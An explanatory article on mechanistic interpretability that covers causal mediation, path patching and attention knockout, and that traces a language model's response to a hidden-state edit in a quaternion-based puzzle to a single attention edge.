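# Finding Which Attention Edges or Adapter Components Carry a Language Model's Response to a Counterfactual Edit

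## What does it mean for one part of a model to carry a causal effect?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It contains many thousands of components that pass numbers to one another, and mechanistic interpretability is research into what those components do. One of its basic tasks is localisation, or finding the parts of a network that matter for a chosen behaviour. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) states explicitly that localisation does not show what computation those parts perform.

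Researchers often start by changing an activation (an intermediate vector that a model computes while it processes a text) so that it encodes a false value. They leave the text unchanged and see the output change to match. The change must have reached the output through some of the model's internal connections, and the problem is to find which ones. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, traced nearly all of the response to one such edit to a single connection. In a second task, they could trace only part of the response, to a set of four connections.

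### Tokens, layers, attention and adapters

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, so every position in the text has its own vector from then on. After the last stage of processing, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

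In between, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in much of this research, has 12 layers, and the model Shih and colleagues edited has 28. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately.

Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP adds. Because the outputs are added, a value that enters the stream at layer 12 is still available at layer 22 unless something in between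 has cancelled it, so a connection can skip many layers. In the 28-layer model, the stream is 3,584 numbers wide.

In attention, the model computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one position's query matches the key of each position up to and including its own by taking their dot product and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the result for that position is the weighted sum of the values. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, which each have their own learned matrices. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. A final matrix combines the results from a layer's heads before they are added to the residual stream. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*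 that after this step, each number in the block's output can contain contributions from all the heads. An attention edge is the connection through which one position receives information from an earlier one in a given layer, either in one head or in all of them.

An adapter is a way to train a finished model further on a narrow task by training relatively few parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze each large weight matrix W and train only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The model then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is the narrow dimension of B and A, and α is a scaling constant. Shih and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32 on every attention and MLP matrix in the model. For a square matrix 3,584 wide, that means training about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million.

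### Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The usual notation is do(X = x). A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part or all of its effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which itself affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

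Write Y(x, m) for the outcome when the cause has value x and the mediator has value m, and M(x) for the value that the mediator takes when nobody interferes with it. When the cause goes from x₀ to x₁, Pearl's definitions come to this:

- total effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))
- direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))
- indirect effect = Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when we change the cause but hold the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when we leave the cause alone but set the mediator to the value it would have had if the cause had changed. Each effect is averaged over many cases.

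If m = 3x and y = 2m + x, raising x from 0 to 1 raises m from 0 to 3 and y from 0 to 7. Holding m at 0 while making the same change in x raises y only to 1, so the direct effect is 1. If x stays at 0 and m is set to 3, y rises to 6, so m carries six of the seven units.

The two parts add up to the total here because the equations are linear. If we add a product term, so that y = 2m + x + xm, the total effect becomes 10, while the direct effect is still 1 and the indirect effect is still 6. The other 3 units appear only when x and m have both changed. Inserting the changed m into an otherwise unchanged system therefore raises y by 6, but restoring the original m in the changed system lowers y by 9, from 10 to 1. Both are fair measurements of what m contributes. Transformers contain many such products (attention multiplies weights by values), so the shares that experiments assign to different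 components need not sum to 100%.

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. If m = 3x and y = 2m − 6x, the total effect of x on y is zero, although m still carries an effect of 6 for each unit of x. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such near-cancellation in real language models, where it led a fast approximate method to miss components that mattered.

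In medicine, estimating these quantities requires strong assumptions, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that neural networks do not have this problem. A researcher can run the same sentence through a network repeatedly, record any component's value in one run and insert it into another, so measuring these quantities takes a few forward passes.

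The vector at a position feeds many later computations, and changing it at the source changes it for all of them. To test a single edge, a researcher has to change the vector for only one of those computations. Pearl's paper also covers this case, under the name "path-specific effects". A variable's new value goes into some of the equations that use it, and the old value stays in the rest.

### Why attention weights and readable values are weak evidence

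Attention weights are easy to plot, but a large weight does not necessarily mean a large causal effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount the criticism of using weights as explanations in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that removing heavily weighted tokens often changed little, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes did great damage. These results are unsurprising because a weight only sets how much of a value vector is added to a sum. The vector may hold nothing relevant to the task, and later layers may not use the result.

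Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compares attention weights with causal effects in a two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves from a list of 128 numbers. It is not a language model, but its attention works the same way. In one first-layer head, position 11 had a weight of 0.101, higher than any other position Konda lists for comparison. Konda then used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one recorded from a different input. Patching position 11 moved the output by less than 1% of the gap between the two inputs. Patching position 31, which had a weight below 0.01, had the largest effect, 3.4%. Ranking positions by that head's weights would therefore have put the most influential one near the bottom. These effects are small, though, and since the weights come from a single head, position 31 may well affect the output through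 another one.

A second shortcut is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Vig and colleagues objected that probes yield only correlations. In three versions of their model, Shih and colleagues found that a probe perfectly recovered the value they wanted to edit, because that value was the token at that position. The next step of the computation followed the edited value in only one version.

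The gap also shows up inside a single model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into features (learned directions, each active only some of the time) and removed them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose features on half of the data and measured on the other half, the difference narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

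Conversely, a failed probe does not prove that a component has no causal effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* reports that middle-layer activations in a vision model that counts objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

### From mediation analysis to circuit discovery

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect of the replacement. To measure a component's indirect effect, they ran the original sentence but gave that component alone the value it had in the altered sentence. In a related experiment on pronouns with GPT-2 small, intervening on only 10 of the 144 attention heads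 matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues adapted this procedure into causal tracing, which adds noise to a model's input and then restores individual activations. They first ran a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and recorded every activation. They then ran it with random noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

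Both methods test components. Path patching tests the connections between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, introduced it in order to measure how much one attention head influences another, with the heads in between frozen at their original values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths through a network. (Attention knockout, a blunter relative, blocks the connection outright.)

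*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automates this slow manual search with an algorithm called ACDC. Starting at the output and working backwards through the network, ACDC replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions shift. If the shift is below a threshold, it permanently removes the edge. On a task that required continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The paper also reports that the results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and, in one case, depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges.

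The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Kramár and colleagues calculate that patching every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, would take 2.7 billion forward passes. They instead refine a method that estimates all the effects at once from gradients, then checks the leading candidates by actual patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared such tools on their benchmark, *MIB*, and found that gradient-based attribution and learned masks were the best ways to locate circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a task.

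### What a localisation claim has to answer

A fast search yields candidates, but showing that a candidate carries an effect takes more evidence. Huang warns that the result of a single-head ablation, which removes one head's contribution during the forward pass, is "not self-certifying". Huang ranks correlation and decodability as the weakest evidence, followed by an intervention effect, then a specific causal contribution, and finally a mechanistic role. Moving from weaker to stronger evidence mostly depends on answering four questions.

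One way to test whether a component carries an effect is to remove it and see whether the effect disappears. If removal eliminates only a quarter of the effect, then most of the effect travels through other parts of the model, or can when that component is missing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that ablation can understate a component's role because dormant backup components take over when the usual one is removed. It also argues that patching can overstate that role.

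Almost any damage to a network can make it perform worse, so a drop in the effect after ablating one component is hard to interpret until ablating a comparable component elsewhere has left the effect intact.

If intervening on a component reduces the effect, putting the component's recorded value back should restore the effect. If it does not, the intervention probably disturbed something besides that component.

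A result found on one dataset may not hold on new data, because a component can do quite different things on different kinds of text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour. Selecting the best of many candidates, such as the 38 that Shih and colleagues tested, makes the problem worse, because part of the top candidate's lead may be due to chance in the particular prompts used. Measuring how much requires testing it on prompts that weren't used to select it.

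## How is a response to a counterfactual measured and traced to an edge?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve trained a model on a small puzzle with eight states and a fixed rule for moving between them, so that any edit to the current state has one correct consequence. They used a puzzle because ordinary text usually has many reasonable continuations once a fact has changed. In the first version of the paper, posted in June 2026 under another title, they asked whether a model computes from the intermediate steps it writes down. They later revised it to compare their edit with activation steering, a common technique that adds a vector to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

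### The Q8 task

The puzzle is a state-tracking task, in which a model reads a series of actions and works out the resulting state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies a family of such tasks where the actions rearrange n objects and the model reports the arrangement after every action. With five or more objects, this is as hard as any task in its complexity class, because all the others can be converted into it. The Q8 task has the same structure but only 8 states, compared with 120 arrangements for five objects.

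Each state consists of a visible coordinate, written as two binary digits, and a hidden bit. The state 10|1 has visible coordinate 10 and hidden bit 1. Of the four moves, Q and W flip the first digit of the visible coordinate, and T and Z flip the second. The final visible coordinate doesn't depend on the order of the moves.

The hidden bit does depend on order. Each move either keeps it or flips it, and which of the two happens depends on the visible coordinate just before the move:

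| Visible coordinate before the move | Q | W | T | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | keep | flip | keep | flip |
| 01 | flip | keep | flip | keep |
| 10 | flip | keep | keep | flip |
| 11 | keep | flip | flip | keep |

Suppose the start state is 00|0 and the moves are T, then Q. T keeps the bit at 00, which gives 01|0. Q flips it at 01, which gives 11|1. In the other order, Q keeps the bit at 00, which gives 10|0, and T keeps it at 10, which gives 11|0. Both orders end at visible coordinate 11 but with opposite hidden bits, so the final bit can't be determined by counting how often each move occurs. The longer sequence T, Q, T, Q, T, T passes through 01|0, 11|1, 10|0, 00|1 and 01|1 before it returns to 00|0.

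The table comes from the quaternion group, whose eight elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, with i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. Q, W, T and Z multiply the current element on the left by i, −i, j and −j. Order matters because ij = k while ji = −k. The visible coordinate records whether the element is ±1, ±i, ±j or ±k, and the hidden bit distinguishes it from its negative. Because −1 commutes with every element of the group, two states that differ only in their hidden bit will still do so after any further moves. The original and edited states therefore always imply opposite next bits, whatever the next move is.

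The bit is hidden only in the sense that nobody can infer it from the visible coordinate; the trained model prints it at every step. The model reads and writes single letters. C, J, F and M stand for the visible coordinates 00, 01, 10 and 11, and P and R stand for hidden bits 0 and 1. For the moves T and Q from 00|0, a correct trace is J P M R.

### Three versions of one model

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model built for programming. Shih and colleagues compared three versions. They left the first unchanged and fine-tuned the second with an adapter to give only the final state. They fine-tuned the third, the running-state model, to write out the state after each move before giving the final one. Both fine-tuned versions trained on the same move sequences and final answers, so if only the running-state model responds properly to an edit, the written steps must be responsible.

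The training set had 3,782 different sequences of one to six moves, each in three wordings, or 11,346 items. The team balanced the hidden bit among sequences with the same length and mix of moves, so a model could not do well by learning that certain mixes usually end in R. The test items used new sequences and a fourth wording.

### Flipping the hidden bit at layer 12

The edit changes the residual stream at the token for the current hidden bit, just before layer 12. At one point in the trace above, the state is 01|0, written J P, and the next move is Q. The edit changes the vector at P so that it encodes 1 instead of 0, but leaves the letter P in the text. From 01|0, Q leads to 11|1, so the unedited run should continue with M R. From the edited state 01|1, Q leads to 11|0, so the edited run should continue with M P.

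The state that the edit encodes differs from the original only in the hidden bit. This matters because patching detects only the components that process the difference between two runs, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In their example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that handle the language. If the edit had also changed the visible coordinate, an edge that carried only the coordinate could have been mistaken for one that carried the hidden bit.

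The edit has rank 16, meaning that it changes the vector along only 16 of its 3,584 dimensions. A patch of this type can be written as

h′ = h + UUᵀ(h* − h)

where h is the original vector, h* is one that encodes the other state, and U is a matrix with 16 perpendicular columns of length one. The product UUᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies in those 16 directions and discards the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a relative of this method called distributed alignment search. It learns a transformation of the vector in which separate groups of coordinates hold separate variables, so that a researcher can swap one variable and leave the others alone.

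In the Q8 task, patching even one direction was enough. When Shih and colleagues instead patched 16 random directions, or everything outside the chosen subspace, the next bit matched the edited state only about 2% of the time. So the edit depends on a few particular directions, not just on how many are patched.

Mueller and colleagues point out that an advantage of patching from counterfactual inputs is that components only take values they would have on some input. A rank-16 patch keeps this advantage only in part, because it combines 16 dimensions of one vector with 3,568 of another, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. However, replacing the whole vector had a comparable effect, so the response does not seem to depend on combining the two vectors.

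The prompt still contains the start state and all the moves, so in principle a model could ignore the edited value and compute the true bit from them. To follow the edit, it has to give the value stored at the latest state token priority over everything earlier in the text.

### Register agreement and CUS

In computing, a register is a small slot that holds a value for the next operation. Register agreement, R, is the fraction of test items on which the model's next hidden bit is the one that follows from the edited state. Write s for the original state, s̃ for the edited one, m for the next move, m·s for the state that the move leads to, p for the hidden bit of a state, and p̂ for the bit that the model predicts. Then

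R = P(p̂ = p(m·s̃))

CUS = P(p̂ = p(m·s̃)) − P(p̂ = p(m·s))

Counterfactual Update Selectivity (CUS) is the rate R at which the model follows the edited state, minus the rate at which it follows the original state. There are only two possible bits, and the two states always imply opposite ones, so the second rate is 1 − R and CUS = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1. On the first test split, the running-state model followed the edited state on 319 of 400 items, so R = 0.7975 and CUS = 0.595.

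R by itself is a standard measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses the name interchange intervention accuracy for a model's accuracy on the counterfactual answers after such a swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that scored entries by faithfulness, the share of examples on which an intervention changed the output as expected. In each case, the researcher changes a variable in a simple description of the task (here, the rule table) to find the expected answer, then makes the corresponding change inside the network. CUS has the advantage that chance performance scores zero.

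CUS runs from 1, where the model always follows the edited state, to −1, where it always follows the original. A value near 0 means that the next bit matches either state no better than a coin flip would. With random patches, the model carried on from the original state, giving an R of about 0.02, which is a CUS of −0.96. A fall from 0.595 to 0 therefore means that the model stopped following the edited state but did not go back to following the original.

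A model would not get a high CUS by copying either. Half the entries in the rule table are flips, so a model that only repeated the edited bit as its next output would be right about half the time and have a CUS near 0.

### Does the model compute from the edited value?

A changed output does not show that an intervention reproduced the model's normal computation, as Shih and colleagues' steering experiments illustrate. In two other tasks, they added steering vectors 77 and 26 times as large as the model's natural change in activation. These vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching in the correct activation after every remaining layer. Inserting the natural activation once, at the steered layer, produced less than 2% of that effect. Steering therefore changed the answers without recreating, at that layer, the activation that normally leads to them. The Q8 edit might have done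 the same, so the team ran two controls to check.

The move-swap control keeps the edited state fixed and compares two moves. From 01|1, Q leads to hidden bit 0 and W leads to hidden bit 1, although both lead to visible coordinate 11. If the edit only made one letter more likely, it would favour the same letter after either move. Only pairs of moves that lead to different hidden bits can reveal this, so the team discarded the rest, which left two of the three alternative moves in every row of the table. The model's prediction matched the result of the move it was given more often than the result of the alternative, by a margin of 0.5745. That margin is close to the CUS, so nearly all of the response to the edit depends on the move.

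The conflicting-continuation control tests whether an activation taken from another text contains information about what came next in that text. The team injected activations from real occurrences of the other state, choosing cases where the next bit in the source disagreed with the bit that the current move required. The model's output matched the current move on 79.75% of items and the source's continuation on 20.25%, a difference of 0.595 (95% confidence interval 0.515 to 0.675).

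The errors on the remaining 20% could come from copying the source's continuation, keeping the original state, or misapplying the rule. These causes are hard to tell apart because there are only two possible bits, and the source's continuation has the same bit that the original state would give. The control puts an upper limit on the amount of copying but doesn't measure the actual amount.

Only the running-state version responded in this way. The same was true in a second model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the running-state version had an R of 0.9265 over 2,000 Q8 items and the other two versions had 0.501 and 0.505. Mistral's move-swap margin was 0.8471 in the running-state version and about zero in the others. These results make it much less likely that the behaviour is specific to Qwen.

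The result is weaker when the model writes its own trace. In the tests above, the researchers supplied the earlier steps, which were always correct. In a further test, the Qwen model generated them, and the researchers kept the 46% of runs in which every step was right up to the edit. R fell to 0.66, below the success threshold of 0.70 that they had set in advance, and the move-swap margin fell to 0.26. The edit still affected later steps, and the final answer agreed with the edited state in 72% of these runs. The search for the edge used supplied traces, where the response was stronger and more regular, so its result may not fully apply when the model writes its own.

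### Scanning 38 candidates

The edited value can leave its own position only through attention edges. The edit enters at layer 12 and the last layer is 27 (counting from 0), so there are 16 layers in which the value can cross to the readout, the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit.

Shih and colleagues tested 38 candidates in this range. Thirty-two were attention edges into the readout, from tokens such as the current hidden bit and the next move. The other six were adapter bands, which are contiguous groups of adapter components removed together. For each candidate, they made the edit at layer 12, removed the candidate during the same forward pass and measured CUS again.

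The scan identifies edges by layer and source token, without specifying a head. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the 7B model has 28 query heads in every layer, so a separate edge for each head would have given 448 candidates per source token. A candidate edge in this scan is evidently the connection across all of a layer's heads. "One edge" is therefore a coarser finding than it may sound, since up to 28 heads could be contributing to it.

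The scan can miss edges that matter because CUS counts only which bit is most probable. If removing an edge lowers the probability of the expected bit from 0.95 to 0.55, the top answer stays the same, so CUS doesn't register the effect, although the edge clearly mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploratory patching, which looks for components that might be involved, and confirmatory patching, which checks a hypothesis about them. They consider discrete measures like CUS better suited to confirmation. A high score in the scan is therefore more trustworthy, since it requires a real change in the answers, than a low score, which is only weak evidence that an edge does nothing.

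### The decision rule

Before scoring, the team set out what a single component would have to do to count as the mediator of the edit:

- Removing it eliminates at least 80% of the baseline CUS.
- Removing a matched control (here, the corresponding edge from the visible-coordinate token) eliminates at most 20%.
- Restoring the component's contribution from the intact edited run recovers at least 70% of what the ablation removed.
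- The model's ordinary behaviour, without the counterfactual edit, remains intact.

On the first split, where the baseline CUS was 0.595, a successful ablation had to lower CUS to 0.119 or less, and the control had to leave it at 0.476 or more. The fourth condition has no numerical threshold, so it requires more judgement than the others.

The threshold is lower for a fixed set of edges removed together. If the controls and restoration also succeed, a reduction of at least 70% counts as strong and one between 40% and 70% as partial. The stated reason is that a spread-out mechanism would fail the 80% test even if the researchers had correctly identified a large part of it.

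These cutoffs are all conventions. Shih and colleagues compare them to the significance level in a statistical test, which theory doesn't dictate either. Fixing them in advance prevents researchers from changing them after seeing the results, but it doesn't make 80% a natural boundary between one mechanism and several. The exact cutoffs make no difference to the single-edge verdicts here, since the best edge in Q8 removed 94% of CUS and the best edge in the companion task, D8, removed 24%. They do matter for the four-edge route in D8, whose average of 68.7% fell just short of "strong".

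### One edge at layer 22

The Q8 scan had a clear winner, the edge at layer 22 from the current hidden-bit token to the readout. The team measured it on two independently sampled splits of 400 items:

| | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUS in the intact edited run | 0.595 | 0.525 |
| CUS with the layer-22 edge removed | 0.035 | −0.050 |
| CUS with the matched control removed | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| CUS with the layer-22 edge restored | 0.595 | 0.525 |
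| Relative reduction from removing the edge | 94% | 110% |
| CUS removed by the next-best candidate | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| Correct next bit without the counterfactual edit | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The edge meets the numerical conditions by a wide margin on both splits. Removing it lowered CUS by 0.560 and 0.575, more than five times as much as removing the next-best candidate.

The reduction can exceed 100% because it is measured against a CUS of zero, and CUS can be negative. On the second split, the ablated model followed the edited state on 190 items and the original on 210, so CUS was slightly negative and the reduction was 110%. If the model were guessing at random, the standard error of CUS over 400 items would be 0.05, and both ablated values are within one standard error of zero. The gap between 94% and 110% is therefore not evidence of a real difference, and the first split does not show that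 6% of the effect travels by another route. One might exist, but a test of this size could not detect an effect that small.

CUS fell to about 0, so removing the edge left the model's prediction of the next bit at chance. A fall towards −1 would have meant that the model had returned to the original state. The obvious explanation is that the readout no longer received the current hidden bit in any form, true or false, but this is hard to reconcile with the 82% and 79% accuracy in runs without the edit.

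The edge's late position in the network fits the team's probe results. The team trained a probe at each layer to read the next hidden bit, which the model has to compute from the current state and the move. In the running-state model, the probes succeeded only in the last layers, reaching 96.5% accuracy at layer 27. In the other two versions, accuracy never exceeded 53.5%. If the current bit reaches the readout at layer 22, the next bit should become readable only after that. The probes cannot confirm that this edge delivers the current bit, but it would have been hard to explain if the next bit had already been readable at layer 15.

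The Mistral results show that training on written states can produce an editable value in more than one model family. Shih and colleagues did not repeat the localisation in Mistral, however, so the finding that a single edge carries the edited value comes only from Qwen.

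## What exactly is removed when an attention edge is masked?

Shih and colleagues removed the layer-22 edge in the Q8 task by masking it, so the readout could no longer attend to the hidden-bit token in that layer. The usual method is attention knockout, which blocks the edited value along with whatever the edge ordinarily carries. It also makes the readout attend more to the other tokens available to it in that layer.

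### Minus infinity before the softmax

For one head, let sᵢⱼ be the score between the query at position i and the key at position j, and let vⱼ be the value at j. The attention weights and the head's result at position i are

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

To knock out the edge from j to i, a researcher sets the score sᵢⱼ to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its exponential, and therefore its attention weight, zero. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so each is multiplied by 1/(1 − wᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ is the weight before the knockout. Models that generate text from left to right already use a mask of minus infinities to stop each position from attending to later ones, so a knockout just adds an entry to that mask. The rest of the forward pass runs as usual.

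Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are 1, 0 and −1 (single numbers here, vectors in a real model). The table compares masking the first edge with setting its weight to zero after the softmax, when the other weights no longer adjust:

| | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First edge masked before the softmax | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | −0.25 |
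| First weight zeroed after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.1 |

Both interventions block the first token's value, but they give different results because each is equivalent to keeping all the weights and replacing that value with a different number. Zeroing the weight replaces it with 0, while masking replaces it with the weighted average of the other values, which is −0.25 here. With that replacement, the output is 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.25.

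Masking an edge changes the other edges' weights more when the masked edge has a larger weight. If its weight is 0.05, the other weights grow by about 5%. If it is 0.9, they grow tenfold, and a token that had very little weight before masking can dominate the head's output.

### Tracing a fact to the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The subject (Beats Music) and the relation (is owned by) both have to influence the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking the edges that carry this information should damage the prediction.

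The team tested a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject tokens or to the other earlier tokens, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They applied each block to every head in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network to see at what depth each kind of token mattered.

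Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. In GPT-2, most of the subject information came from the last token of the subject's name. The probability usually held up when the last position could still attend to that token, and typically fell by 50% to 100% when it could not.

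Part of the 60% drop had nothing to do with the subject. Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the first token of a prompt did substantial damage whatever that token was, and in many prompts it belonged to the subject. When they left the first token readable, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. They attribute this to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Renormalisation would explain why such a bias matters so much, because if a head puts most of its weight on the first token, masking that token greatly increases all the other weights. The two peaks came in the same order either way, but the size of a knockout effect clearly depends on more than the information in the blocked tokens.

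### How information gets round a cut

Masking an edge in only one layer can miss a connection that matters. When Geva and colleagues narrowed the window to one layer in GPT-2, blocking the relation tokens no longer changed the prediction significantly. A likely reason is that the last position can read the same tokens in many layers. If the mask covers only layer 20, the last position may already have read the information in layer 18, and that information stays in its residual stream. This is why they block several layers at once. Wider windows locate the connection less precisely, and they also do more damage simply because they remove more.

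The effect of masking an attention edge can depend heavily on how many layers the mask covers. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a robot-control model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model completed 93.5% of attempts in one set of tasks. Masking attention from the movement tokens to the instruction in every layer cut this to 39%, but masking it one layer at a time left success close to normal. In contrast, masking attention to the image at just the most vulnerable layer reduced success to 4%, so the model depended on a narrow stretch of the network for visual information.

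Masking an edge in every layer still leaves an indirect path, because a token in between can attend to the source and the destination can then attend to that token. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a study of models that answer questions about images. They placed the question after the image and blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. On 250 yes/no pairs, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.532. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same length lowered accuracy by only 0.008, so the model did use the direct connection. But the tokens between the question and the answer position could still attend to the question, and the answer position could still attend to those tokens. The drop of 0.056 therefore measures how much the answer depended on direct attention to the question. Its total dependence on the question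 could be much larger.

With the question before the image, blocking the same edge changed accuracy by only +0.004, while blocking the answer position from reading the image lowered it by 0.096. The question still had an influence, because its position before the image changed the vectors at the image tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues showed this by comparing those vectors with vectors from the image alone. The answer position could therefore pick up some of the question's influence by reading the image.

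A cut stops information completely only if it blocks every path from source to destination. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* by Lorup (2026) tests a model in which one role reasons privately and then makes a public statement. A second role may read the statement but not the reasoning. Lorup replaced the private reasoning with a passage of equal length from another example, kept the public words the same, and measured how much less likely the second role's actual reply became. In three versions of the model, the log-probability fell by more than 0.05 per token in 23.6% to 39.3% of cases, even though a mask stopped the second role from reading the private text. The private text could still affect the reply because the model had computed the public words' internal vectors while attending to it.

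Lorup then blocked the edges from the private text to the public statement as well. In all 13,734 comparisons, the scores with the original and replacement reasoning were identical to the last bit. Lorup notes that this is partly true by construction, because if no path leads from the replaced text to the scored words, the model does the same arithmetic in both runs. Comparing the scores is therefore a good way to check whether a cut is complete, since even a tiny difference would reveal an open path.

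In Q8, a complete cut would stop every later position from attending to the hidden-bit token in all 16 layers from 12 to 27. The layer-22 mask blocks only one position in one layer. However, the value may have few other routes through other tokens. In the trace J P M R, the edit is at P and the model predicts the next hidden bit at M, the next letter. If no separator token comes between them, the value can reach M only through another layer.

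Leakage makes an edge look less important than it is, and so does self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one. Neither can explain why masking one layer removed 94% of CUS. They matter more for the other 37 candidates, whose effects they may have hidden.

### One head or a whole layer

The term "edge" covers connections of very different sizes. In the knockouts by Geva and colleagues, the mask applies to all the heads in a layer, so one "edge" consists of parallel connections, one per head. Much of the work on circuit discovery instead uses the word for a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Under that definition, a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7 are connected by an edge through the residual stream at a single position.

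A result for a whole bundle may not hold for any single head in it. *Deneb-Vritra*, by Khan, P and Shaik (2026), examines Laya, a model that chooses between options that each have a name and a description. When the researchers moved each name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version often followed the name. The model scores each option at a marker token in front of it, so they blocked every marker from attending to its own option's name. Doing this in every head of layers 14 to 17 cut how often the model followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. With the names in their original places, accuracy hardly changed (90.3% to 90.0%).

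Khan and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, and the largest effect was 8.8 percentage points. To remove a head, they replaced its entire output with its average, whereas the four-layer mask blocked only what heads read from the name. Replacing the entire output should be the more drastic intervention for a given head, but no single head came close to the effect of the mask, which covered 64 heads. Before the experiments, they had written down predictions about where the model reads the name and how few heads are involved, and both were wrong.

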